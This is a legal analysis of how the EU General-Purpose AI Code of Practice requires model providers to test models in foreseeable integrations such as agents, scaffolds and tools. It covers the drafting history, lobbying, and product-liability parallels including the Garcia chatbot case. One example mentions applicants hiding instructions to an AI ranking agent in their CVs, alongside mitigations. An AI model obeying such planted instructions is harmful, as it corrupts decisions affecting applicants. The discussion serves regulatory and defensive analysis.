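The fifth integration appears eight months after release, when a start-up connects several hundred copies of the model to home batteries and has them trade electricity. This could disturb the grid if the copies all sell at once. At release, nobody had planned this use for the model and nobody was using a similar model this way, and the start-up means no harm. The second paragraph of Appendix 3.2 therefore does not require the provider to test the integration before release.

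The provider still has to think about uses of this type. Appendix 1.3.3 lists access to critical infrastructure and interactions with other AI systems as sources of risk, so the general danger was arguably foreseeable even if the product wasn't. Measure 3.2 also requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, and a provider might use some of this testing to see how copies of the model behave together. The result could change if an employee had proposed a similar product before release, because the provider would then arguably have "considered" it.

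Once the provider learns of the battery traders, they become an integration in current use, and point (2)(b) will apply to them when the provider tests its next model.

### What the provider must write down

Several measures require the provider to record what it assumed about integrations.

| Provision | What the provider records | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 7.1(2) | How people have used the model and how the provider expects them to use it | Model Report |
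| Measure 7.2(2) | The reasonably foreseeable conditions in which its case for accepting the risk would no longer hold | Model Report |
| Measure 7.3(1)(b) | Uncertainties and assumptions about how others would use the model and integrate it into AI systems | Model Report |
| Measure 7.3(1)(e) | How evaluators elicited the model, and how scores compare across versions and test settings | Model Report |
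| Measure 10.1(2) | A detailed description of how AI systems integrate the model, as far as the provider is aware | Internal file, for the AI Office on request |

In a useful entry under Measure 7.3(1)(b), the provider in the example might state that it expects most customers to run coding agents for a few hours at a time, does not know how the partner's office assistant will handle permissions, and has not tested large groups of copies.

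Measure 7.2(2) uses a standard of reasonable foresight, which partly makes up for the knowledge condition in point (2)(b). If a provider knows of no customer that connects a similar model to the power grid, it has no such integration to match in its tests. It must still list such connections if they are reasonably foreseeable and would undermine its case for release.

Measure 10.1(2), like point (2)(b), covers only what the provider is aware of. But the provider must keep this documentation for at least ten years after the model goes on the market and keep track of the key decisions in its assessment. The AI Office can therefore ask why the provider left an integration out. A provider that described an agent in its records for one model will also find it harder to claim that it didn't know about that agent when testing the next model.

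The AI Office normally receives the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. It can allow up to 15 more business days if it believes the provider is acting in good faith and the provider sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must include the information under Measure 7.2 but need not include the assumptions about integrations under Measure 7.3. For up to three weeks, the Office may therefore know what would undermine the provider's reasoning without knowing which products the provider had in mind. The public may never learn this, because under Measure 10.2 providers publish only summaries, and only where these are necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. A downstream provider may therefore be unable to tell whether anyone tested the model in a setup like its own.

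### When a provider can test less

The matching rules apply only to a full risk assessment, which a signatory must complete before placing a model on the market and repeat after certain later changes. At other times, the signatory runs lighter-touch evaluations under Measure 1.2, at trigger points such as a stage of training or a new level of user access, and these need not follow Appendix 3. Halfway through training, for example, it could run an automated set of questions with no tools connected. It may have to look more closely if the result is worrying, but a reassuring result doesn't replace the full assessment before release. Within a full assessment, the signatory may reuse earlier work on the same model that is still appropriate. Results from an old scaffold may no longer be appropriate if much better scaffolds have appeared since.

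The Code also relaxes some duties for a "similarly safe or safer" model, separately for each systemic risk. Under Appendix 2.1, the provider must compare the model with a safe reference model that either completed the full process with an acceptable result or was on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025. The provider must also know the reference model well. It is presumed to know its own models well enough, but for another company's model it would need enough information, including the weights, to carry out the full assessment itself.

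Besides setting conditions on benchmark scores and affordances, Appendix 2.2 requires that the provider not reasonably foresee any materially different risk scenario for the new model. Foreseeable integrations count even if nobody has built them. If the provider designs the new model to control industrial machinery and the reference model never had that role, the new model will probably not qualify for risks involving such machinery.

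The status mainly removes requirements for outside scrutiny. The provider no longer has to use independent evaluators before release, give outside researchers free access afterwards or, in general, publish a summary of its Model Report. Neither Appendix 2.2 nor Appendix 3.2 expressly removes the duty to match tests to the expected use context. However, Appendix 2.2 refers to "exempted and/or reduced" parts of the assessment, and recital (c) lets the degree of scrutiny vary with the risk. A provider could use both to argue for less thorough internal tests.

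The July 2025 rule is a weak point. A model from before that date can serve as the reference even if its provider never tested it as Appendix 3.2 requires, and the agents now available for it may be far better than those of 2025. A new agent that works equally well with both models raises the risk from each without changing the comparison between them. The main safeguard is that a model can't be a safe reference if there are reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable. If it loses that status, a provider that relied on it has six months to find another reference or complete whatever it skipped.

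Outside these exceptions, the Code does not specify how demanding the tests should be. A paper summarised by the European Commission proposes deciding this by proportionality, a general principle of EU law. An evaluation passes the first step, suitability, if it provides enough information about a specific risk. It passes the second, necessity, if no less intrusive evaluation would provide comparable information. The last step weighs benefits against burdens. In the example, a second full set of tests might fail the necessity step if the provider's coding agent and the open-source agent had nearly the same scaffold and tools.

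### Whether the rule suits agents

Gardhouse and colleagues criticise how the Act handles agents but view the Code more favourably. They read Appendix 3.2 as requiring tests of models inside larger systems. A provider might, for instance, have to give an agent a long task such as managing customer requests and watch for unintended actions as conditions change. But they argue that risk management has to continue during deployment, because a model provider cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only once its model is in a particular agent with particular tools. They also think external evaluations at set intervals are poorly suited to misuse that unfolds over a long period. Because the Code lets providers choose the measures they consider "appropriate", Gardhouse and colleagues expect divergent interpretations that will complicate enforcement.

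The Code partly addresses timing by requiring signatories to keep monitoring a model after release and to reassess it when a material change in its integrations undermines their case for accepting the risk. But the chapter doesn't cover the companies that control those integrations. In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Carey (2025) argues that the Act's division between models and systems leaves a gap. The Act recognises systemic risk at the level of the model, but the system in which that risk materialises may escape meaningful oversight unless it belongs to a high-risk category. Appendix 3.2 narrows the gap by bringing likely systems into the model's tests, but it can't close it, because the start-up with the batteries has no duty under Article 55, however dangerous its product.

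Carey also objects that the Act leaves private companies to decide what the risk is. Appendix 3.2 is a good example, since much of it depends on the provider's own scenarios and knowledge.

Even a conscientious provider may lack good methods for testing how AI systems fit together. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, screened 4,259 documents for audits that examine this and found 58. Nearly two-thirds of these proposed or conceptualised a method instead of applying an existing one, and fewer than a third dealt with general-purpose, generative or multimodal AI. The review also cites an earlier finding that 57.3 percent of responsible-AI measures target the model and 3 percent target the full system. Its searches ended in November 2024, so it misses more recent work on agents.

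Davis and colleagues divide integration audits into those that examine links between components, between a system and its environment, or between several systems. The examples in Appendix 3.2, scaffolding and tool access, concern links between components. A provider whose tests matched only these examples would miss the danger in the battery example, which comes from many copies acting on the same grid.

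Nannini and colleagues defend the Act's general approach. They argue that the legislature deliberately avoided a separate category for agents so that it would not have to keep updating definitions, and that the existing framework already addresses the risks of agents in principle, although applying it takes dedicated analysis. They are writing mainly about the rules for systems, but the point also applies to the Code. Its phrase "scaffolding and/or tool access" describes an agent without using the word, and it should still apply when agents look quite different. This is a good reply to the claim that the Code overlooks agents, but it does not address the objection about the limits of a provider's foresight.

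Some of the uncertainty comes from the Act itself. In the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026), the commentary's general editor, Christoph Winter, says that many of the most consequential provisions on general-purpose AI "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation". The AI Office could settle several of the questions about Appendix 3.2 without amending the Code, because recital (i) also requires signatories to interpret the chapter in accordance with the Office's guidance. A short note on the meaning of "known" and "similar" would decide most of the arguable cases above. The chapter's chairs and vice-chairs asked for such guidance in their statement on the Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter. They also asked for regular reviews of the text, for example every two years.

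## How the wording was disputed while the Code was drafted

The knowledge test in Appendix 3.2 was added late in the drafting. In March 2025, four months before the final Code, the draft still required providers to consider "reasonably foreseeable" integrations, whether or not they knew of them. The chairs and vice-chairs published three drafts, and each treated other companies' products differently.

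The first draft appeared in November 2024. The second followed on 19 December and the third on 11 March 2025, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). The chairs received 354 survey responses on the first draft and 336 on the second. In the second and third drafts, they added short notes explaining what they had changed and why. The final text has no such notes, although some of the most important wording on integrations changed between the third draft and the final text.

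| Point | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integration into systems | Test in a representative system and in a maximum-risk one | Test for own products; some providers must make licensees test | Take "reasonably foreseeable integrations" into account | Match planned or considered integrations, and known ones used with similar models |
| Elicitation | "Best-in-class" | State of the art, with targets for engineering hours | State of the art, without targets | At least state of the art, matched to expected use |
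| Affordances | 12 items, including access to tools | 13 items, adding computing power and physical systems | 13 items, adding scalability and users of downstream systems | 13 items, much as in the third draft |
| Monitoring after release | Reassess at least every six months | Licensees must share evidence if other methods fall short | Choice of methods; best efforts to cooperate with licensees | Choice of methods; providers must monitor their own systems |

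### From foreseeable systems to known ones

Sub-Measure 10.5 of the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) required tests in two kinds of system: one representative of those in which people were meant to use the model or foreseeably would, and one that revealed the model's "maximum potential to pose systemic risks". The provider of the model behind the refund agent would have had to test it in something like a customer-service agent, and then in the most dangerous setup its evaluators could build. The chairs left open how providers that publish their weights or sell only to other businesses could do this.

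The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) dropped the maximum-risk system. Under its Measure 10.5, a provider planning its own product would test the model with the same kind of scaffolding or tools as that product. A provider with no products of its own would have to enforce licence terms requiring each licensee to evaluate the model in a representative system. The licensee's tests had to be as rigorous as the provider's, with some allowance for the licensee's resources.

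Read literally, the wording left a large gap. The licence clause applied only to providers that did not use the model in any system themselves, so it did not cover a company that sold both a chatbot and API access. For products that such a company's customers built, the only requirement was a general one that evaluations be able to assess the model "when integrated into an AI system".

Measure II.4.7 of the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) closed that gap by requiring every signatory to take "reasonably foreseeable integrations" into account, as necessary and appropriate to the risk. It replaced the licence clause with a duty to make best efforts to cooperate with licensees and downstream providers, which applied only if the provider had no systems of its own and too little information about other people's. The chairs said the main change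 was that "information collection through licensing" was no longer mandatory. This understated the change, because the second draft would have made licensees run evaluations as well as hand over information.

The draft referred to foreseeable integrations, while the final text refers to planned, considered and known ones. This strengthens the case against reading "known" in Appendix 3.2 as "ought to have known", because the drafters had written a foreseeability test for this purpose and did not keep it in that appendix. However, a draft has no legal force, and the final Code must still be interpreted in light of its purpose, which counts against providers who deliberately stay ignorant.

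The final Code also dropped foreseeability from the rule on risk scenarios. The third draft had required providers to base these scenarios on "reasonably foreseeable uses and misuses", whether negligent, reckless or wilful. Measure 2.2 of the final text requires only an appropriate number of scenarios in appropriate detail.

Both the wording and the application of "expected use context" changed during drafting. The first draft required evaluations to match a model's "planned usage context" and gave testing in several European languages as an example. The second and third drafts changed "planned" to "expected" but kept the rule separate from the one on integrations, and their examples still concerned languages, images and other types of input and output. The final text applies the term to scaffolds and tools, so it now helps determine which agents a provider must imitate.

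### Elicitation, affordances and monitoring

The second draft suggested numerical targets for elicitation, the work of getting the most out of a model in tests. For the most severe risks, a provider would put roughly as much effort into elicitation as into its leading non-safety research. The target was 75 percent of the engineering hours of its largest non-safety project, or 33 percent for lower risks. The chairs removed these targets in the third draft, explaining that they did not suit the size and structure of many providers and "would not be sufficient either". The second reason seems right, since a team can spend many hours on a poor scaffold.

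The final text does not set a number of hours. In recital (a) of the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories recognise that they will often need at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the systemic risk. The third draft had a similar exception for simple but rigorous tests. Under such an exception, a provider whose model plainly cannot write working code could probably avoid building an elaborate agent to test for cyber offence.

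The list of affordances changed much less, and access to tools appears in every version. The second draft was inconsistent about whether signatories had to consider the list. Under section 3.4, they "commit to considering" the sources of risk, including the affordances in section 3.4.3, but under Measure 8.1 they "may consider" them. The third draft called them "potential" sources and required every risk scenario to draw on them. It also counted the end-users of any AI system that integrates the model. The final Code has the same thirteen entries in the same order, with small wording changes.

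The drafters changed their minds more than once about when a provider could rely on earlier tests. The second draft allowed less testing if most AI safety researchers would expect two models to have a very similar risk profile and if the models' scaffolding and deployment context also matched closely. The third draft limited the exception to models derived directly from a safe one. The chairs warned that a broad definition of similar models could open "a big loop-hole" and asked for critical feedback. The final category, "similarly safe or safer" models, is broader than the third draft's in that it does not require one model to derive from the other, although a known difference in affordances can still disqualify a model.

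The second draft went furthest on monitoring. If a provider could not learn enough by other means, it would have had to enforce licence agreements that required its customers to share key evidence about systemic risks. A suggested target was for half of all licensees to report actionable evidence on the highest risks. A provider with 10,000 licensees would have needed such reports from 5,000 of them, and any provider whose customers had nothing to report would have missed the target.

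The third draft removed numerical targets throughout. The chairs wrote that the monitoring targets were inflexible and "vulnerable to specification gaming", meaning that a provider could meet a target without achieving its purpose. To avoid unnecessary work, they also replaced re-evaluation every six months with triggers such as a material change in how systems use the model. The draft let providers choose their own monitoring methods but required them to make best efforts to get information from licensees and downstream providers if those methods failed. The final text covers this cooperation mainly in recital (e), which encourages it.

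### Microsoft's case for stopping at the model

Microsoft argued against system-level duties in papers to the German economics ministry. Germany, like other member states, has a representative on the AI Board, which had to assess the Code together with the AI Office. The entry *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2024) in the German parliament's Lobbyregister names Microsoft Deutschland GmbH as the sender. The company's stated aims include a sensible division of responsibility between providers of AI systems, their users and the developers of the underlying models. It registered the entry in June 2024, before work on the Code began.

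In *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, which it sent on 10 February 2025, Microsoft argued that several commitments went beyond the Act by extending to AI systems. It wanted the Code limited to practices that providers could carry out "exclusively at the model layer". In particular, it asked the drafters to remove evaluation for "all existing and future system-level deployment scenarios" relevant to a risk, arguing that the Act's high-risk rules already covered system-level assessment.

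Microsoft overstated what the draft required. Measure 10.5 covered a provider's own planned products, when relevant to the risk, and a representative system for each licensee, not all existing and future scenarios. Microsoft would have had a stronger argument against the licence clause, which could have required thousands of small companies to test for dangers that few of them understand.

Microsoft also wanted to limit monitoring after release, saying that such monitoring could raise privacy problems and conflict with the requirements of highly regulated customers. It thought providers need only receive reports from the companies that build and use systems, investigate those reports and act where appropriate. The privacy concern is serious, since a bank may have good reasons not to let a model provider read its traffic. But reports only help if someone notices the problem and connects it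 to the model.

The company returned to the subject on 8 April in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*. It argued that the Code should not oblige model providers to "conduct, mandate, or report on system-level evaluations", and should treat system-level context only as an "optional risk management indicator". It accepted that providers could offer tools and best practices to help others meet the high-risk rules.

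Microsoft proposed removing Measure II.11.1, but that measure concerned external assessment, as Microsoft recognised elsewhere in the paper. The rule on integrations was Measure II.4.7. The wrong number was probably a slip, but it leaves some doubt about how much of II.4.7 Microsoft wanted to delete.

Microsoft also asked the drafters to remove harmful manipulation from the list of risks that every signatory must assess. It argued that the risk was a poor fit for a code about models, because manipulative behaviour depends heavily on how a company designs and deploys a system and typically emerges only once the model is inside one. Microsoft may well be right about how manipulation arises, but that is a good reason to test the model inside a system.

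The papers reached the ministry after the feedback deadlines, which were 15 January for the second draft and 30 March for the third. The register does not record whether the ministry passed the papers on, and the chairs credited their changes to "stakeholder feedback" without naming anyone. Some later changes match what Microsoft wanted, but this does not show that Microsoft caused them.

### The case for testing models in use

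In preamble point (i) to Section III of the second draft, the chairs gave their own reason for looking beyond the model itself. They wrote that the section generally concerned models, not systems, but that some risks are "often best identified, assessed, evaluated, and mitigated" by considering how a model could be integrated and deployed. Conditions of use also mattered for testing under Measure 10.3 of the same draft, which required external validity, meaning that a test result also indicates how the model behaves outside the test. Evaluators could help to show this by recording how their setup differed from real conditions.

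On this view, giving a model a scaffold during a test does not amount to regulating a product, because evaluators need realistic conditions to find out what the model can do. A provider could, for example, test its model with a command line and a web browser without judging whether any particular coding agent is safe to sell. Microsoft's phrase "system-level evaluations" could mean either kind of assessment, but the company's argument is much weaker against realistic model tests than against assessments of finished products.

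The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, made a related case for regulating models. Responding to the third draft, its director, Gaia Marcus, compared models to car engines, for which regulators set safety standards instead of certifying each vehicle built with the engine. The comparison partly supports Microsoft's position, since nobody expects an engine maker to test every car. But an engine maker that only ran its engines at idle would learn little about how they behave on a motorway. The analogy therefore supports testing models under realistic conditions, though it doesn't settle how many kinds of downstream system the tests should represent.

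Other critics of the third draft focused on disclosure and rights. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which took part in three of the four working groups, objected that the draft moved "further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act" and made disclosing most meaningful information about models optional. Better disclosure would help downstream providers understand the models they build on, but it would not require model providers to test anything new.

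The broader duties in the early drafts also had practical problems. Nobody can be sure of having found the system in which a model is most dangerous, so a provider could never show that it had fully complied with that part of the first draft. The licence clause in the second draft would have relied on licensees to run tests as rigorous as the provider's own, which a criminal group would not attempt and a small software firm could not do for biological weapons.

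### Whether the high-risk rules fill the gap

Microsoft's main legal argument was that the Act already regulates systems. This is largely right for some agents, such as one that ranks job applicants. If the model provider also had to assess such an agent for the same harms, it would duplicate much of the work the Act already requires.

But a system is high-risk only if it falls into one of the Act's categories, such as recruitment or safety components of critical infrastructure. General coding agents, web-browsing agents and the refund agent in the earlier example ordinarily do not. The Act's bans on certain practices and its transparency rules can still apply to them, but the risk-management duties in Articles 9 to 17 do not. These agents are also among the most relevant to cyber offence, because they can run code and reach other computers. Carey criticises this gap between models and systems.

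Even for a high-risk system, the two assessments cover different risks. The firm behind the recruitment agent would check whether the agent treats applicants fairly, but would have no particular reason to check whether the underlying model could help write ransomware. The high-risk rules also offer little protection against people who build a system to break the law.

A delay to the high-risk rules has also weakened the argument. When Microsoft wrote its papers, most of these rules were due to apply from August 2026. The AI Omnibus has since postponed them, so for now they cover no agents. Microsoft could not have accounted for the delay in early 2025, but anyone who makes the same argument today has to address it.

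The chairs did accept a version of the argument for some types of risk. The third draft removed large-scale illegal discrimination from the risks that every signatory had to assess. The chairs explained that some serious risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", including the rules on AI systems. They kept cyber offence and loss of control, which the high-risk rules address much less well. This line is easier to defend than Microsoft's because it depends on whether another law deals with the harm, not on whether the harm appears in a system.

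All three drafts also raised the possibility of separate measures for models used in agents. The final Code has no such measures, so agents that are not high-risk depend on its general provisions about tools, integrations and expected use.

### What each side got

The final Code meets Microsoft's objections to mandating, conducting and reporting evaluations to different degrees. Providers do not have to make their customers run evaluations, and the third draft had already dropped that requirement when Microsoft objected to it in April. Providers do have to run tests that match certain integrations, but these are tests of the model, and the Code does not require providers to judge anyone else's product. The Code meets Microsoft's objections least on reporting, since a provider must explain in its Model Report what it assumed about integrations and must keep a description of the systems it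 knows of.

Recital (b) also supports both sides. The early drafts said that the relevant sections "generally" referred to models and not systems, whereas the final chapter sets a firmer boundary because it is "only relevant" for providers of models. However, the early preambles committed providers to take account only of systems they built themselves, while recital (b) extends the principle to foreseeable system architecture and software without that limit.

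Microsoft failed to make system-level context optional, and harmful manipulation is still one of the four specified risks. Providers must also monitor their own systems. Those who wanted broader duties kept the list of affordances and a minimum rule on matching tests to expected use, but lost the maximum-risk system, the licence clause and the foreseeability test for integrations. The foreseeability test is probably the biggest loss, because it would have covered an unusual product that a careful provider could have predicted but had never heard of.

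After the third draft, the law firm Slaughter and May noted that a number of large model providers had said they would not sign the previous version. It is hard to tie any refusal to sign to this dispute, because companies had many other complaints. In its papers, Microsoft also objected to the rules on copyright, trade secrets, security and outside evaluators. Meta's stated objection in July, that the Code restricts innovation, was much broader than the treatment of integrations. Despite its objections, Microsoft had committed to signing by 30 July 2025, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*.

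## How product safety and liability law decide which uses are foreseeable

The foreseeability test that the drafters removed from the rule on integrations is much older than the AI Act. EU product law has long required manufacturers to consider how people will use their products, including in ways the instructions forbid. Lawyers and judges therefore have a method for deciding which uses a company should have expected, and a model provider could try to apply it to a model.

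### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

The law starts from a product's intended purpose, which is the use its maker specifies, and adds other uses the maker could have predicted. The General Product Safety Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2023/988), which covers most consumer goods, treats a product as safe if it presents little or no risk under normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use. Manufacturers must also consider which other products people will foreseeably use with it, and whether children or other vulnerable people will use it. The Machinery Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2023/1230), due to replace an older directive in January 2027, requires a risk assessment that includes reasonably foreseeable misuse. This means use that differs from what the instructions describe but may result from readily predictable human behaviour.

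The European Commission's Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product rules, says that a product's design can show its intended use. A manufacturer therefore can't escape its duties by describing the purpose very narrowly. But the guide limits foreseeable use to behaviour that is both lawful and readily predictable.

The AI Act applies the same method to AI systems. Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose as the use the provider specifies, including its context and conditions, whether in the instructions or in sales material. Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside that purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Both definitions concern systems, whereas the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) does not mention an intended purpose.

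A company that makes hedge trimmers might state that its product is for adults who cut hedges with both hands on the tool. It then considers what else people will do with it, such as holding it in one hand while leaning from a ladder or pulling out a stuck twig with the motor running. The company has to change the design where it can, add protection against the risks that remain, and warn users about any that are left. Two switches that stop the blade when either hand lets go would protect the person on the ladder better than a label would. The company doesn't have to stop someone from threatening a neighbour with the trimmer, even though that use is easy to imagine, because it is unlawful.

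Suppose a firm sells an AI agent that ranks job applicants, and specifies that a recruiter will read each application before rejecting anyone. A busy recruiter will predictably reject everyone below the top ten without reading further. Some applicants will hide instructions to the agent in their CVs, and others will use AI to write CVs designed to score well. The firm could make the agent hold each rejection until someone has opened the application, and remove hidden text from CVs before the model reads them. A warning is the last remedy here too, because Article 9 of the EU AI Act sets much the same order of remedies for high-risk systems.

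These steps depend on the firm being able to predict how its product will behave, which is harder for an AI agent than for a hedge trimmer. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace.

### The new Product Liability Directive

Product safety law governs what manufacturers do to keep people safe, while liability law decides who pays when someone is hurt. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, includes software in its definition of a product. DataGuidance's *EU*, a notice of the directive's publication, cites Recital 13, under which developers of AI systems should count as manufacturers. Under the directive, an injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between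 them, but not that the manufacturer was at fault.

As corrected in May 2026, the directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Member states have until 9 December to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Nicolas (2026) reported in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that Germany's new law covers apps, software and AI systems from that day. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company, because directives bind states. National courts would have to interpret their existing law to fit the directive as far as possible.

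Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which does not mention software. If a firm launches an agent in 2027 on a model released in 2026, the new directive clearly covers the agent, but it is less clear whether it covers the model as an older component.

Only natural persons can claim, and only for death or personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, or loss of data that isn't used for professional purposes. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a company selling an agent under its own brand is liable without fault for injuries, but not for lost money. If the refund agent in the earlier example pays out €8,000 by mistake, the shop has no claim under the directive.

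Under Article 7, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's reasonably foreseeable use, its ability to keep learning, and the foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it. So a court judging a voice assistant would also consider the door locks and heaters that people connect to it.

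The Commission's original proposal referred to the "reasonably foreseeable use and misuse of the product", as EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* records. The final article mentions only use. The change is probably small, because under the directive's preamble foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a lapse of concentration at a machine. The preamble also states that warnings alone cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

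### Component makers and their defence

A general-purpose model inside someone else's product fits the directive's definition of a component, which covers any "tangible or intangible" item integrated into a product or connected to it. Article 8 makes the manufacturer of the whole product liable, even if the defect comes from a component that it chose to integrate. The component's manufacturer is also liable, but only if the component is defective and made the product defective.

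The component's manufacturer also has a defence under Article 11(1)(f). It is not liable if it proves that the product's defect is attributable to the product's design or to instructions from the product's manufacturer.

Suppose a software firm uses another company's model to build an assistant that reads prescriptions aloud and reminds people to take their medicine. A user takes the wrong dose and falls ill. The likely legal outcome depends on what went wrong.

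| Cause of the wrong dose | Software firm | Model provider |
|---|---|---|
| The model misreads a clearly printed prescription | Liable | Liable if this makes the model itself defective |
| The firm's code sends the model another patient's prescription | Liable | Not liable, since the model worked properly |
| The firm asked for a version that never tells users to check the dose | Liable | Can rely on the defence about instructions |
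| An update to the model makes it worse at reading numbers | Liable if it had agreed to receive updates | Liable if the update made the model defective |

The first case is the hardest. No model reads every prescription correctly, so a court would have to decide how accurate people are entitled to expect a general-purpose model to be. If the provider advertises the model for health care, people can expect greater accuracy. If its documentation rules out medical use but thousands of developers build medical assistants with it anyway, the provider would struggle to argue that this use was unforeseeable. It could still argue that a developer that ignored the documentation and added no checks of its own had designed a defective product.

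If both companies are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from either, and neither can use a contract to exclude its liability to that person. The companies can then argue over who bears the cost. Article 12 protects some small software firms by allowing a manufacturer that integrates their software to agree in advance not to recover its losses from them. The largest model providers are too big to qualify for this protection.

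### Control after sale

The 1985 directive suited goods that did not change after they left the factory. A manufacturer could defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose later. The new directive keeps this defence except where the defect comes from software, an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety, and that cause is within the manufacturer's control.

Under Article 4(5), control includes the ability to supply updates. A provider that runs its model on its own servers has that ability. Suppose users discover six months after release that long conversations make the medicine assistant's model mix up two drugs. If the model needed an update to stay safe and the provider never supplied it, the provider can't escape liability by showing that nobody could have found the fault at release. A provider that has published its weights can release a corrected version but can't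 make anyone install it, so the extent of its control is open to argument.

The directive therefore keeps a manufacturer responsible after release while it still has practical control over the product, such as the ability to change it. The manufacturer doesn't have to supply every improvement, because under Article 7 a better version released later does not by itself make the old one defective.

### How far the test carries over to models

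A hedge trimmer's maker can compare what people do with the use it specified. If a model provider specifies "general assistance with text and code", hardly anything a developer does will depart from that purpose. The provider's acceptable-use policy fills part of the gap by identifying what counts as misuse. Product law would also require the provider to consider violations of that policy, because people predictably ignore instructions. A ban on writing malware would therefore be a reason to examine how well the model resists requests for it.

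A provider cannot, however, tell from a policy which permitted products people will build. The manufacturer of a trimmer can discover most of the misuse by watching a few dozen people in their gardens, because the trimmer's shape limits what anyone can do with it. A general-purpose model has no such limits. Its provider could still foresee types of use, such as agents that can spend money or control equipment, without predicting each product. The General Product Safety Regulation and Article 7 of the European Union directive already require something similar when they refer to other products that people can be expected to use with the one being assessed.

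The component defence is a poor fit for Article 55. It is fair in liability law because the injured person can still claim against whoever designed the product. But the start-up with the batteries has no duty under Article 55, so if the model provider could argue that the danger came from the start-up's design, nobody would have to assess that danger. The distinction behind the defence is still useful because it separates a fault in the model, which the provider can test for, from a fault in the product around it.

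The Blue Guide's limit to lawful behaviour does not carry over to models, because it would exclude most cyberattacks and any attempt to make a biological weapon, and the Code requires signatories to assess both risks. The limit isn't universal even within product law. Article 3(13) of the AI Act refers to foreseeable human behaviour without requiring it to be lawful. Under Article 13 of the Product Liability Directive, a defendant's liability is not reduced when a third party also helped to cause the damage. A criminal's involvement would therefore not by itself protect the maker of a defective product, although the injured person would still have to prove the defect.

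Product law's approach to knowledge suits AI models better than the actual-knowledge test in point (2)(b) of Appendix 3.2. Under the directive, a manufacturer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect given "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" at the time, regardless of what its own staff knew. A replacement for the actual-knowledge test could be based on this rule.

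Liability law also differs from the Code in timing. A court considers one product after an injury, when the use that caused it may look obvious. A model provider has to make its assessment before release, when thousands of products are possible. The harms covered differ too. A single wrong dose can lead to a liability claim but falls far short of a systemic risk, whereas a cyberattack that cost businesses billions might give no individual a claim under the directive. Product safety law is a closer parallel to the Code because it also requires an assessment before sale, though usually of a much narrower product.

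Under Article 9 of the EU's Product Liability Directive, a claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. A provider's Model Report might qualify, since it lists the conditions under which the provider's case for releasing the model would no longer hold. A claimant injured under one of those conditions would have good evidence that the provider had foreseen it. This could tempt providers to write vaguer reports. But withholding a report would also be risky, because courts presume a product was defective if the provider fails to disclose relevant evidence.

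### *Garcia* and the claim against Google

American courts have begun to consider when a model provider is liable for another company's product. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, concerned an app on which people talk to chatbots that play characters. Megan Garcia sued the app's developer and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had used the app for months, died by suicide. She argued that Google had made a component of the app.

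The order of 21 May 2025 decided only whether the case could continue, so the judge took Garcia's allegations as true. Under Florida law, a component maker can be liable if the component was itself defective and caused the harm. It can also be liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, and the integration made the product defective and caused the harm. The directive has no equivalent of this second ground for liability, because it requires a defective component.

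Garcia alleged that the model behind the app was "invented and initially built at Google" by engineers who then left to found the company. The judge held that this would not be enough if it meant only that the app used technology similar to what Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and had supplied computing services without which the app could not exist. The judge held that these claims sufficiently alleged substantial participation. She contrasted them with an earlier case in which a company's work designing car seats with a carmaker was not enough, since most components are designed to work inside some finished product.

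On this reasoning, a provider that only sells API access would probably not be a substantial participant, although it could still be liable for a defective model. A provider whose engineers spend months helping a customer design an agent would be more likely to be one. The facts in *Garcia* were also unusual. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, describes how the technology began inside Google, how its developers took it with them when they left, and how Google later licensed it and hired key engineers. Google disputed the whole theory, and its spokesperson said that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app "or any component part of it", according to The Star's *Google, AI firm must face lawsuit filed by a mother over suicide* (2025).

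The order also used two standards of knowledge. For the claim that Google had aided the developer's wrongdoing, Garcia had to show that Google had actual knowledge, not just that it should have known. The judge found support for actual knowledge in alleged internal reports about the dangers of LaMDA, the Google model on which Garcia said the app was built. For negligence, Garcia had to show that the defendants' conduct had created a foreseeable "zone of risk" and that they were in a position to control it. She did not have to show that they could have foreseen this particular death.

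That negligence test would suit model providers fairly well. It concerns a general type of harm, which a provider can consider before release, and its second condition excludes risks the provider can do nothing about. A provider that can restrict or update its model has some control over what happens in a customer's product, though often much less than the customer has.

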